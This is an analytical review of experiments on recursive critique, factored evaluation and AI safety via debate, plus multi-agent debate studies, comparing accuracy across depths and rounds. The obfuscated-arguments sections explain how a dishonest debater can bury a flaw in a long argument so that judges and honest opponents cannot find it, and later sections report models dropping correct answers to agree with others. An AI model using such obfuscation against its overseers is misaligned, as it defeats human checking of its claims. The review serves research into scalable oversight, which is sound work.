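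A debater could not have conceded like that. In these experiments, critics see everything written at the levels below, and they may accept both of the texts they assess or reject both. Nobody is assigned to object. Both texts can also be wrong, whereas in most debates with assigned answers at least one side is right.

### People judging people

Wen and colleagues recruited 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, and randomly assigned them to different levels. The participants answered 64 multiple-choice questions in each of five subjects, taken from Chinese university English tests (CET-6), university entrance exams (Gaokao) and civil service exams. Only two of the five subjects went to level three. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

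| Subject | Plain answer | Level one | Level two | Level three | Minutes, by level | Confidence, by level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CET-6 English | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 67.2% | 18.4, 17.0, 15.8, 14.2 | 3.1, 3.3, 3.5, 3.8 |
| Gaokao maths | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% | 14.6, 14.6, 15.5, 14.1 | 3.2, 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 |
| Gaokao Chinese | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | – | 17.8, 13.9, 10.3 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.1 |
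| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | – | 16.7, 16.0, 15.0 | 3.9, 4.2, 4.3 |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | – | 16.3, 15.5, 12.6 | 3.8, 4.0, 4.0 |

Accuracy rose at all twelve steps, and people generally took no longer at the higher levels even though they had more to read. Wen and colleagues conclude that a critique of a critique is easier than a critique.

That conclusion goes beyond what was measured. Level-two critics were scored on their answers to the exam question, not on whether they were right about the critiques. A critic who copied the answer from one of the two critiques at random would match the accuracy of level one. It is more informative to compare each level with the texts it read. Averaged over the five subjects, level-one critics scored 11.4 points higher than the plain answers, and level-two critics scored 4.6 points higher than the level-one critiques.

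Practice may also explain some of this. People had to finish one level before others could critique it, and feedback sessions led to changes in the guidelines along the way, so participants at later levels were probably more experienced.

### Better evaluation or more opinions?

A level-two verdict draws on the work of five people, so it should beat one person's answer even if nobody evaluates anything. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took the same amount of work, counting each answer or critique as one unit. A level-two critique and the texts it builds on take five units in total, the same as five plain answers or two answers and three critiques of them.

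| Method | Units of work | Average accuracy, five subjects |
|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| One level-one critique | 3 | 75.7% |
| Majority of five plain answers | 5 | 75.8% |
| Majority of three level-one critiques | 5 | 78.8% |
| One level-two critique | 5 | 80.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from having more people. Voting among five answers, with no criticism, gives about 72% of level two's gain over a single answer.

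Level two's remaining advantage over a vote among level-one critiques is 1.6 points, or five questions out of 320. The margin of error on the level-two figure alone is about 4 points either way. By subject, level two's lead over the best vote ranged from zero in Chinese to 4.0 points, or fewer than three questions, in maths. Level three beat the best vote by 3.9 points in English and 2.6 in maths. A higher level never did worse than the best vote requiring equal effort, which is some evidence in its favour, but I wouldn't put much weight on gaps this small.

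The evidence for evaluation at level one is better. A single critique was as accurate as a vote among five plain answers and took only three units of work. Reading two worked answers seems to have helped people more than counting votes would have.

The unit of work puts critics at a slight disadvantage, because critiques were often quicker to write than answers. In Chinese, the whole process up to a level-two verdict took about 74 minutes of human time, compared with 89 minutes for five plain answers.

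Wen and colleagues also used a "naive vote" as a baseline, which counts the answers in all the texts the critic read and breaks ties at random. At level one, this baseline tests very little because two votes with random tie-breaking have the same expected accuracy as one answer. At level two, the naive vote averages 74.1% and the critics 80.3%, so the critics did more than follow the majority of what they had read. But each critic could also attempt the question, which adds a fifth opinion, and the naive vote gives the plain answers as much weight as the more accurate critiques.

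It would have helped to settle this if some critics had seen only the letters chosen at the lower levels, without the reasoning. Any resulting drop in accuracy would have shown how much the arguments contributed.

### People judging AI

The method is meant for overseeing models that outperform their overseers, so Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with harder questions and AI-written texts. The same participants judged the work of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the larger Qwen2.5-72B, on the last multiple-choice questions of the Gaokao maths exam and on reading questions from a test for English majors. The models wrote everything below the level participants were judging. The table gives the participants' accuracy and, in brackets, the accuracy of the AI texts they had just read.

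| Task and model | Person alone | Level one | Level two | Level three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% (46.1%) | 56.3% (47.7%) | 54.7% (50.8%) |
| Maths, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% (63.3%) | 70.3% (61.7%) | 65.6% (64.1%) |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% (52.3%) | 67.2% (61.7%) | 64.1% (64.8%) |
| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% (65.6%) | 64.1% (65.6%) | 71.9% (68.0%) |

Almost all of the gain came when people first saw the models' answers. After that, accuracy did not rise steadily as it had in the earlier experiment. It was lower at level three than at level two in three of the four rows and higher in the last. The percentages correspond to 64 questions per row, which means people were right on 159 of 256 questions at level one, 165 at level two and 164 at level three. Their average lead over the AI texts was 5.3 points at each of the first two levels and 2.2 points at the third.

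People's confidence was a poor guide to changes in their accuracy. In maths, confidence rose from 2.2 when they worked alone to between 3.2 and 3.6 at level two. From level two to level three it moved by less than 0.2 in every row, while accuracy changed by between −5 and +8 points. Level three did not reliably save time either. On the smaller model's maths it took 17 minutes, down from 24 at level two, but on the larger model's maths it took 23 minutes, up from 21.

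People can outperform the AI without evaluating any critiques. Suppose a person knows the answer to 15% of the questions and otherwise copies a model that is right half the time. That person scores 57.5%, which is 7.5 points higher than the model, without reading its reasoning. The advantage shrinks as the model improves and disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The experiment didn't include a comparison with voting that took equal effort, so it can't rule this strategy out.

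The choice of questions also matters. Wen and colleagues removed those that a model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong are where an overseer would most need to catch mistakes, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer is unlikely to write a critique that exposes the error.

### Models judging models

When models filled every role, critiques at all three levels mostly failed to beat the accuracy of the plain answers. Wen and colleagues tested a range of language models on competition maths, graduate-level science, common falsehoods, general knowledge and yes-or-no reading questions, and averaged the scores over ten runs.

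They then looked more closely at two small models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, on five sets of questions, giving ten series. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly in one to six of ten attempts. Level one was more accurate than the plain answers in all ten series, but level two was less accurate than level one in seven. Level three was more accurate than level one in five and less accurate in the other five. Accuracy rose at every level in only three series: both models on maths, and Qwen on general knowledge.

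Majority voting is a weak baseline on these questions, so a critic can beat it without being very good. When a model gets a question wrong most of the time, the majority answer will usually be wrong too. In eight of the ten series, a majority vote over seven plain answers was less accurate than a single answer.

The paper's most useful numbers on accumulating error measure how often a critic was right, depending on whether the two texts it judged were right.

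| Texts from the level below | Gemma at levels one, two, three | Qwen at levels one, two, three |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64.3%, 89.8%, 92.8% | 98.4%, 97.1%, 98.9% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3%, 46.5%, 51.1% | 55.5%, 55.7%, 52.3% |
| Both wrong | 13.6%, 4.8%, 2.7% | 1.1%, 1.6%, 1.3% |

Qwen almost always agreed with the two texts when both were right or both were wrong. When only one was right, Qwen sided with it little more than half the time. A critic like that can hardly raise accuracy. For example, if both texts are right in 50% of pairs, both are wrong in 30%, and only one is right in 20%, the texts are right 60% of the time on average. Qwen's level-one rates would make the next verdict right 60.6% of the time.

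After reading two correct answers, Gemma was wrong 36% of the time at level one but only 7% at level three. After reading two wrong answers, its chance of giving the right one fell from 14% to 3%. In the repair model's terms, both *e* and *r* shrank when the texts agreed, so correct and wrong verdicts alike became more stable.

This looks like mistakes at one level spreading to the next, but hard questions would produce the same numbers. When both texts are wrong, the model would probably have got the question wrong unaided. To measure how much the texts themselves mislead the critic, researchers would have to give it wrong critiques on questions it normally gets right.

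### Three explanations for the gains in people

Wen and colleagues suggest that higher-level critics attend less to details and more to general principles of evaluation. In their own example, however, the level-two critic settles the question by checking a detail, which kind of pottery the text mentions. Researchers wrote that example to illustrate good practice, so it is weak evidence of what participants usually did, and the experiment didn't measure what the critiques were about. The time people took doesn't support the idea particularly well either. Maths had the largest gain in accuracy by level two, 24 points, and it was the only subject in which people took longer at level two than on a plain answer.

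Another suggestion is that earlier critiques give a critic a structured analysis to build on. This would explain why critics beat the naive vote, and why Chinese critiques took so much less time at level two. But critics should then also clearly beat votes that took equal effort, and their lead over those votes was tiny. The structure also did not stop the models from following two wrong critiques, although people may use it more sensibly.

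The last suggestion is that people find it easier to compare two things than to judge one by itself. If this were the main cause, most of the gain should come at level one, where comparison begins, and later levels should add less. The averages fit that, with gains of 11.4 points at level one and 4.6 at level two. But participants also first see someone else's opinion at level one, so pooling opinions would produce the same pattern. And a multiple-choice question already requires people to compare options before any critique exists. The models gained little from comparison, since Qwen did barely better than chance when one text was right and the other wrong. Wen and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for people, which would show whether human critics could pick the right text from such a pair or ever rejected two wrong ones.

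## Experiments with trees of subclaims

In Wen's experiments, a bad critique could sway the next critic. With a tree of subclaims, each person can judge one step without seeing the other steps. One judge's mistake then can't mislead the other judges, but it can still make the final verdict wrong.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought tested this in 2020 with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations". The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotations from the review to undermine it.

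The judges did not see the review. At depth 0, they saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw the supporting and rebuttal quotations. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotations, and a judge saw one step at a time. For example, one judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, while another estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average.

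At least four people judged each step. Ought ranked the probabilities they gave, took the value at a chosen percentile, and accepted the step if that value was above a chosen threshold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Percentile and threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
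| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Precision | 100% | 82% | 91% |
| Recall | 8% | 36% | 42% |

Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accept. Ought cared most about precision, because accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake. The analysis covers 49 trees and 2,722 judgements, but the published counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees.

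Accuracy seems to rise with depth, but judges at depth 2 accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim than at depth 1. Ought acknowledges that the results don't show whether accuracy differs between the two depths.

Ought also chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with precision above 80%. This can make judges look more accurate than they were. At depth 0, judges had no evidence, and when they had to choose between true and false, they were right about only 20 of 51 claims. The fitted settings still give a precision of 100% at that depth, because only two claims passed and both happened to be true.

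With three other settings at depth 2, accuracy was 55%, 59% and 67%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

The fitting also means that the rule changed with depth. With seven or eight judgements per step, the 1st percentile is practically the lowest judgement. At depth 2, a single judge who gave any step a probability well below 23% could therefore cause the whole claim to be rejected, whereas the depth-1 rule ignored the most sceptical judges.

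Depth 2 did not clearly do better, even though two other features of the experiment favoured it. Judges of the main claim could read up to 600 characters at depth 2, compared with 400 at depth 1, and Ought had told the experts to write claims that suited a depth-2 tree.

### What the one-bad-step rule costs

Rejecting a claim whenever one step fails gives judges more chances to reject a true claim by mistake. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10% of the time, a true claim with five steps survives with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, as in the no-repair formula.

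Now suppose a false claim has one bad step, which judges catch 70% of the time. If the claim has five steps, judges accept it only if they miss the bad step and accept the four sound ones. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.20. The table extends the example to other numbers of steps, assuming half of the claims are true.

| Steps | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Accuracy |
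|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 59% | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 35% | 12% | 75% | 62% |
| 20 | 12% | 4% | 75% | 54% |

With more steps, judges accept fewer false claims, but precision doesn't improve, because they reject true claims at the same increasing rate. They reject the extra false claims by luck, objecting to a step that was actually sound.

Precision improves if a longer argument forces a liar to include more bad steps. With two bad steps out of five, only 7% of false claims survive, and precision rises to 90%. Precision also improves if smaller steps make bad steps easier to spot.

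Smaller steps can also protect recall, but only if they are much easier to judge. A five-step tree accepts 90% of true claims, as the one-step version does, only if the judge's rate of wrongly rejecting a step is about 2% rather than 10%.

These calculations assume that mistakes on different steps are independent. If the mistakes cluster in a few badly built trees, more of the other true claims survive.

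In Ought's results, recall rose slightly between depths 1 and 2, but the fitted threshold also fell from 69% to 23%. A more lenient threshold can make up for the extra steps, so the rise is consistent with the arithmetic.

Ought also looked for the causes of mistakes at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the judges wrongly rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of these rejections. In six of the 12, the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous to fit into a small tree, and Ought suggests making those trees deeper.

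In the same settings, judges accepted nine false claims. In eight cases, they overlooked that key evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, so could not state this objection.

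A deeper tree might have exposed this gap by giving the reviewer's reason its own step. Ought hoped to show that a depth-5 tree could handle more claims than a depth-2 tree, but doesn't seem to have published a test of this. When Evans (2020) shared the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, the commenter Wei Dai said they did "not seem very conclusive" and asked whether more would follow.

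### Debates that follow one branch

Ought needed judgements on every step, which would take a lot of work in a large tree. A team at OpenAI instead tested debates in which people followed a single branch (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*, 2020). The questions came from a book of physics puzzles. One was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges found it confusing.

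In each round, both debaters made a short argument of two to four claims and then objected to parts of the other's argument. If the other side contested an objection, the next round could be about that objection alone. This continued until the debate reached a depth limit or neither side contested anything. The judge then picked the winner of the last round, who won the whole debate. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

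The researchers had turned to this format because free-form debates were unreliable, even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on each one. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. Recursion made these tactics harder to use, but it also made ambiguous words easier to exploit.

In one debate about a melting iceberg, the dishonest side argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement stays the same. A debater can use whichever meaning suits the branch under discussion, and a judge who concentrates on that branch may miss a switch they might have caught by comparing both parts of the argument.

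The team's solution was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate later took, so it can't adjust the statement's meaning to fit. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team proposed substitutes, such as asking a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

### Flaws that neither side can find

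Cross-examination does not help when the honest debater doesn't know where the flaw in the dishonest debater's argument is. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about whether two pipes squirt water equally far. She was confident that they did, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, and she couldn't find the faulty step.

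In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a large argument with a few bad steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are bad. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A judge would see much the same thing if the long argument were sound and a dishonest debater claimed it had a flaw somewhere.

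Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but finding its factors is far harder. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but knowing which one would help an honest debater factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest side might convince the judge that the proof behind the test is much easier to check than the search for factors.

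They also give a method from formal logic for defending a false claim F at any depth. The liar picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because a false statement implies anything. If A is true, the second claim is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and the liar can defend each by splitting it in the same way.

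| Depth | Final statements | False statements | Chance that a given statement is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 99.9999% |

At depth 10, an honest debater who has to guess at each split reaches the false statement in one of every 1,024 debates. The prime-counting debate, which has twenty splits, also works only if Bob can tell at each split which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If he has to guess every time and only one number is wrong, his chance of reaching it is about one in a million.

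A liar who makes more mistakes is only slightly easier to catch. In another counting example, Barnes and colleagues note that after each random choice between two halves, half of the remaining errors can no longer be caught. With eight errors at the start, an average of one can still be caught after three splits, but only 0.008 after ten.

In these examples, greater depth makes the verdict less reliable even though the judge makes no mistakes and the honest debater says nothing false. In the repair model, depth lowers *r* because the honest side becomes less likely to find the step that would correct the verdict. The logic example also shows that a longer argument need not contain more bad steps, which was one way Ought's rule could have gained precision.

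Honest arguments can get unwieldy too. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments about physics, and each had around 30 statements with less than half of the tree expanded. In the final statements, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about 4 percentage points, for example 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% confident. Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps, so people like them probably couldn't make such fine distinctions.

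### How much the physics debates can prove

Barnes and Christiano report no accuracy figures for different depth limits. The team had planned to compare many verdicts statistically, but decided they would learn faster by running debates among themselves, looking for failures and changing the rules. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

Barnes said in a podcast interview with Filan (2021) that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for this work. She said of obfuscated arguments that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had written several such arguments and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that nobody had tested this systematically.

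She was still uncertain in 2025, when she commented on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) and found it plausible that the recipe doesn't work for arbitrary claims. She also thought the honest debaters in her trials might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Irving replied that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The absence of obfuscated arguments from those experiments' reports is therefore weak evidence that such arguments are rare.

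### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by designing prover-estimator debate, which doesn't require the honest side to locate the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a human can check directly. If Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she earns a reward that grows with the size of the error.

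Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice can't tell which one he is badly wrong about, so she will probably pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Alice therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw.

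But Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat an honest argument that depends on every detail. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one that still holds if the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that such an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they leave open how often that happens. Barnes pointed out that their stability requirement excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct.

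In the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ, which is higher for more fragile arguments. A claim that needs all of its *q* subclaims has ρ = *q*. In the example with published papers, where two thirds of them support the claim, ρ = 4.

An honest Alice can guarantee herself an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ at depth *d*, on a scale where the largest possible reward in the last round is 1. With ρ = 4, this is 1/64 at depth two and about one in four million at depth ten. In a deep tree, the guarantee therefore provides only a tiny difference in reward between honest and dishonest play for training to use, even if neither side makes a mistake.

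Better rules can't remove this problem entirely. Li and colleagues prove that finding a false subclaim takes on the order of ρᵈ queries under any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. A single mistake does the most damage in arguments where every subclaim is necessary. In those arguments, ρᵈ equals *q*ᵈ, the number of endpoints in the whole tree, so debate saves few or no queries compared with checking every endpoint.

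### Training small models to play the game

Guan and Hou tried to train language models on this protocol in 2026. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters as both prover and estimator, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. Larger models from OpenAI and Google took the human's place and checked the final subclaims by majority vote.

The estimator was trained after every batch of debates to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its stated probability and the truth (1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one). The prover was trained after every fifth batch to increase its reward.

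Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6. The prover's average reward remained mostly negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. With the two larger models, the estimator's Brier score still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero.

A published debate from the 3-billion-parameter run shows what went wrong. The prover's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and its second and last subclaim had no direct relation to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, although it could read the passage.

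This drift could make errors accumulate with depth. Once a subclaim loses its connection to its parent, a correct verdict on it doesn't help answer the original question. If 20% of splits drifted, 51% of the final subclaims at depth three would still bear on the main claim. But Guan and Hou did not measure how often splits drifted, and one transcript isn't enough to tell whether deeper trees were affected more.

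They argue that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of model size. The protocol rewards honesty when both sides respond well to each other, but they think ordinary training doesn't reliably lead models to play that way. Similar results at three model sizes give their argument some support.

The evidence better supports more modest explanations. The estimator was trained directly on verdicts about which subclaims were true, with no opponent to beat, and it still barely improved, which suggests that the models were too weak for the task or that the verdicts were too noisy. The prover also barely changed, which isn't surprising, because it received only about 20 updates in a run of 100 batches and was penalized for moving away from the original model. The experiment therefore can't show how the incentives would affect a prover that learned.

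Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their trees were shallow, and they had no measure of whether provers hid flaws. For future work, they recommend getting reliable verdicts, coherent subclaims and a well-calibrated estimator before training the two sides together. If training still failed then, the evidence for a structural problem would be much stronger. The experiment mainly shows that models of this size struggle to build and assess the trees the protocol requires.

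### Other trees of arguments

No published experiment seems to have trained or tested recursive debate at several depths while keeping everything else the same. Some related systems use trees of different sizes, but they don't have two debaters competing for a judge's verdict.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024) compares two depths. At depth one, a model writes an argument for a claim and an argument against it. At depth two, it also writes an argument for and against each of those two arguments. A fixed formula combines the arguments' estimated strengths into a verdict. Accuracy varied with the dataset and the model.

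Deeper trees also require many more judgements. In *ART* (2026), a model compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument under the same parent. With two of each under every parent, this takes 20 comparisons at depth two and 1,364 at depth five. The system can discard low-confidence branches, so a doubtful judgement does not have to affect the verdict, whereas under Ought's rule one doubtful step could be enough to reject the whole claim.

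*Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) gives the clearest recent report of harm from deeper debate. It describes a system that finds limitations a scientific paper doesn't mention. A model playing a sceptic proposes a limitation, another defends the paper, and a moderator can ask for a more specific follow-up. The system allows only one level of follow-ups, because going deeper found few additional limitations and substantially reduced precision.

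This is the opposite of what Ought hoped to gain from deeper trees, and the way the two systems use each node can explain the difference. In Ought's system, an extra step is another test that a claim has to pass, while in *Tree-of-Concerns*, an extra node is another candidate for the list of limitations, and so another chance to include a wrong one.

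## Round-by-round results when models discuss without a judge

In multi-agent debate, several language models, called agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then answer again. After a few rounds, a vote usually decides the group's answer. Unlike in AI safety via debate, agents don't have to defend a side, they may change their answers, and there is no weaker judge. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) popularized the method.

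Each agent answers in every round, so researchers can see how accuracy changes as the discussion gets longer, which few judged debates allow. An agent that reads other agents' arguments before answering is in roughly the same position as a judge, so the rates at which agents give up right answers and correct wrong ones are relevant to judged debate. The group's accuracy is less relevant because it also depends on how the votes are spread. Results in multi-agent debate also depend heavily on agents giving in to each other, which debaters with assigned sides can't do.

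### Early gains that level off

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, formed teams from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. The agents spoke in turn, each seeing everything said before it. In a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions and ten pairings of models, most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round, and further rounds added little. The share of questions on which all three agents agreed levelled off at about the same round.

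That timing suggests that accuracy plateaus because all the agents already agree, so another round changes little. In the repair model, by contrast, accuracy levels off while new mistakes and corrections continue to offset each other.

The main experiment used four rounds and 798 questions. Working alone, the weaker models were right 41.3% of the time on average and the stronger ones 62.3%. The teams scored 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last, so they beat their best member even though weaker agents outnumbered it.

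Speaking order had a larger effect on whose answer won. Xu and colleagues looked at questions where the two models gave different answers when answering alone and the team ended up with one of those answers. The stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

One question asked how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. The stronger model correctly chose the shaft's diameter when it answered alone. When it answered after two weaker agents that had chosen the key's thickness, it adopted their answer, and no agent mentioned the shaft's diameter again. When the researchers instructed it to be less agreeable, it kept its correct answer, and both weaker agents switched to that answer in the second round. Across all the teams, this instruction raised accuracy by 1.6 points.

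In *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents answered maths problems from four sets. On three of the sets, accuracy rose in the early rounds and then declined.

### Flat and falling accuracy

Other experiments found little or no early gain. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on maths problems with pictures. As the number of rounds increased, accuracy fluctuated or stayed level, and on competition maths it drifted slightly downwards.

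Adding agents helped more than adding rounds. Increasing the number of agents from two to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on competition maths and from 66.6% to 70.2% on the picture problems, though not steadily. More agents also means more votes, so the gain may not come from discussion. Across seven sets of text questions and five models, three agents that discussed for two rounds scored on average only 0.6 points higher than a vote among five independent answers.

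Li, Duan and colleagues also tested a version with assigned sides, in which one agent had to oppose the other for three rounds. For all five models, this version scored lower on average than a single plain answer. The loss was 13 points with Llama 3.1 8B but less than 2 points with Qwen2.5-14B.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from articles of the Japanese Civil Code. The experiments used Qwen3-8B and a ranked vote, and varied the number of rounds from one to five and the number of agents from two to five. Accuracy declined gradually with more rounds and rose modestly with more agents. Each year's test had only 73 to 109 questions, so the exact slope is uncertain.

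In one case, the statement was that a creditor holding a pledge on land pays its management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three agents correctly answered yes in the first round. In the second, one agent objected that the legal article didn't mention the exception for contracts. The other two repeated the objection, and the group changed its answer to no. Nguyen and colleagues note that they instructed agents to critique earlier answers, which may have encouraged needless doubts. They suggest stopping as soon as everyone agrees, which would have kept the right answer here but would also prevent later rounds from correcting unanimous mistakes.

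Discussion wasn't harmful overall in that study. With Qwen3-8B, the standard version with voting scored 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for a vote among three independent answers. But with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 68.5%, below the 73.1% for independent answers.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared votes before discussion with votes after two rounds. They tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from three models, on 100 questions per subject and repeated each test five times. The table shows five of the groups.

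| Group | Common sense | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral 7B | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |

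All ten groups became less accurate on common-sense questions, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Seven became less accurate on general knowledge, but six became more accurate on school maths. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all ten groups got worse on common sense.

Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling them they would be rewarded only for correct answers did not clearly reduce this, and in many cases they gave up right answers more often.

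Some of the measured losses may come from answers the software failed to read rather than from errors of reasoning. The Mistral group's 24.4% on general knowledge, for example, is about what guessing among four options would score. Another study, described next, found this problem. When it limited replies to 350 tokens (roughly 270 words), 82% of one model's answers in the last round of discussion ended before the model had stated a choice. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced discussion's apparent harm from 26.3 points to 3.3.

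### Comparing discussion with revising alone

Every round of discussion also gives agents another attempt at the question. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of discussion from the effect of another attempt by having some agents revise their answers alone. They formed groups of ten copies of one small model. Each agent answered independently in the first round and revised its answer in the second and third. In the discussion condition, it received the other nine agents' answers and shortened reasoning. In the revise-alone condition, it received only its own previous answer. In another control, it received reasoning about unrelated problems. All the groups ended with a vote.

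One task, GSM-Hard, consists of school maths problems with unusually large numbers. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other test had 100 questions. The researchers ran each test three times. The table gives accuracy after the third round of discussion, first for the average agent and then for the group's vote.

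| Model and task | Agent, revising alone | Agent, discussing | Group, revising alone | Group, discussing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 54.0% | 56.1% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 32.2% | 36.9% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM-Hard | 37.3% | 14.4% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Hard | 62.2% | 59.9% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 42.4% | 43.8% | 47.7% | 45.0% |
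| Ministral-3-8B, MMLU-Hard | 63.5% | 59.0% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

The groups that revised alone scored higher in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard rose in every round whether agents discussed their answers or revised alone, and it ended higher when they revised alone. With discussion, it rose from 25.6% for a single first answer to 58.8% for the group at the end. Without the control, this rise would have looked like a benefit of discussion. Part of it may come from the prompts, since the first prompt limited working to four lines and the revision prompt did not. Xu's pilot, in which accuracy rose until the fourth round, had no comparable control, so some of its gain could also have come from repeated attempts.

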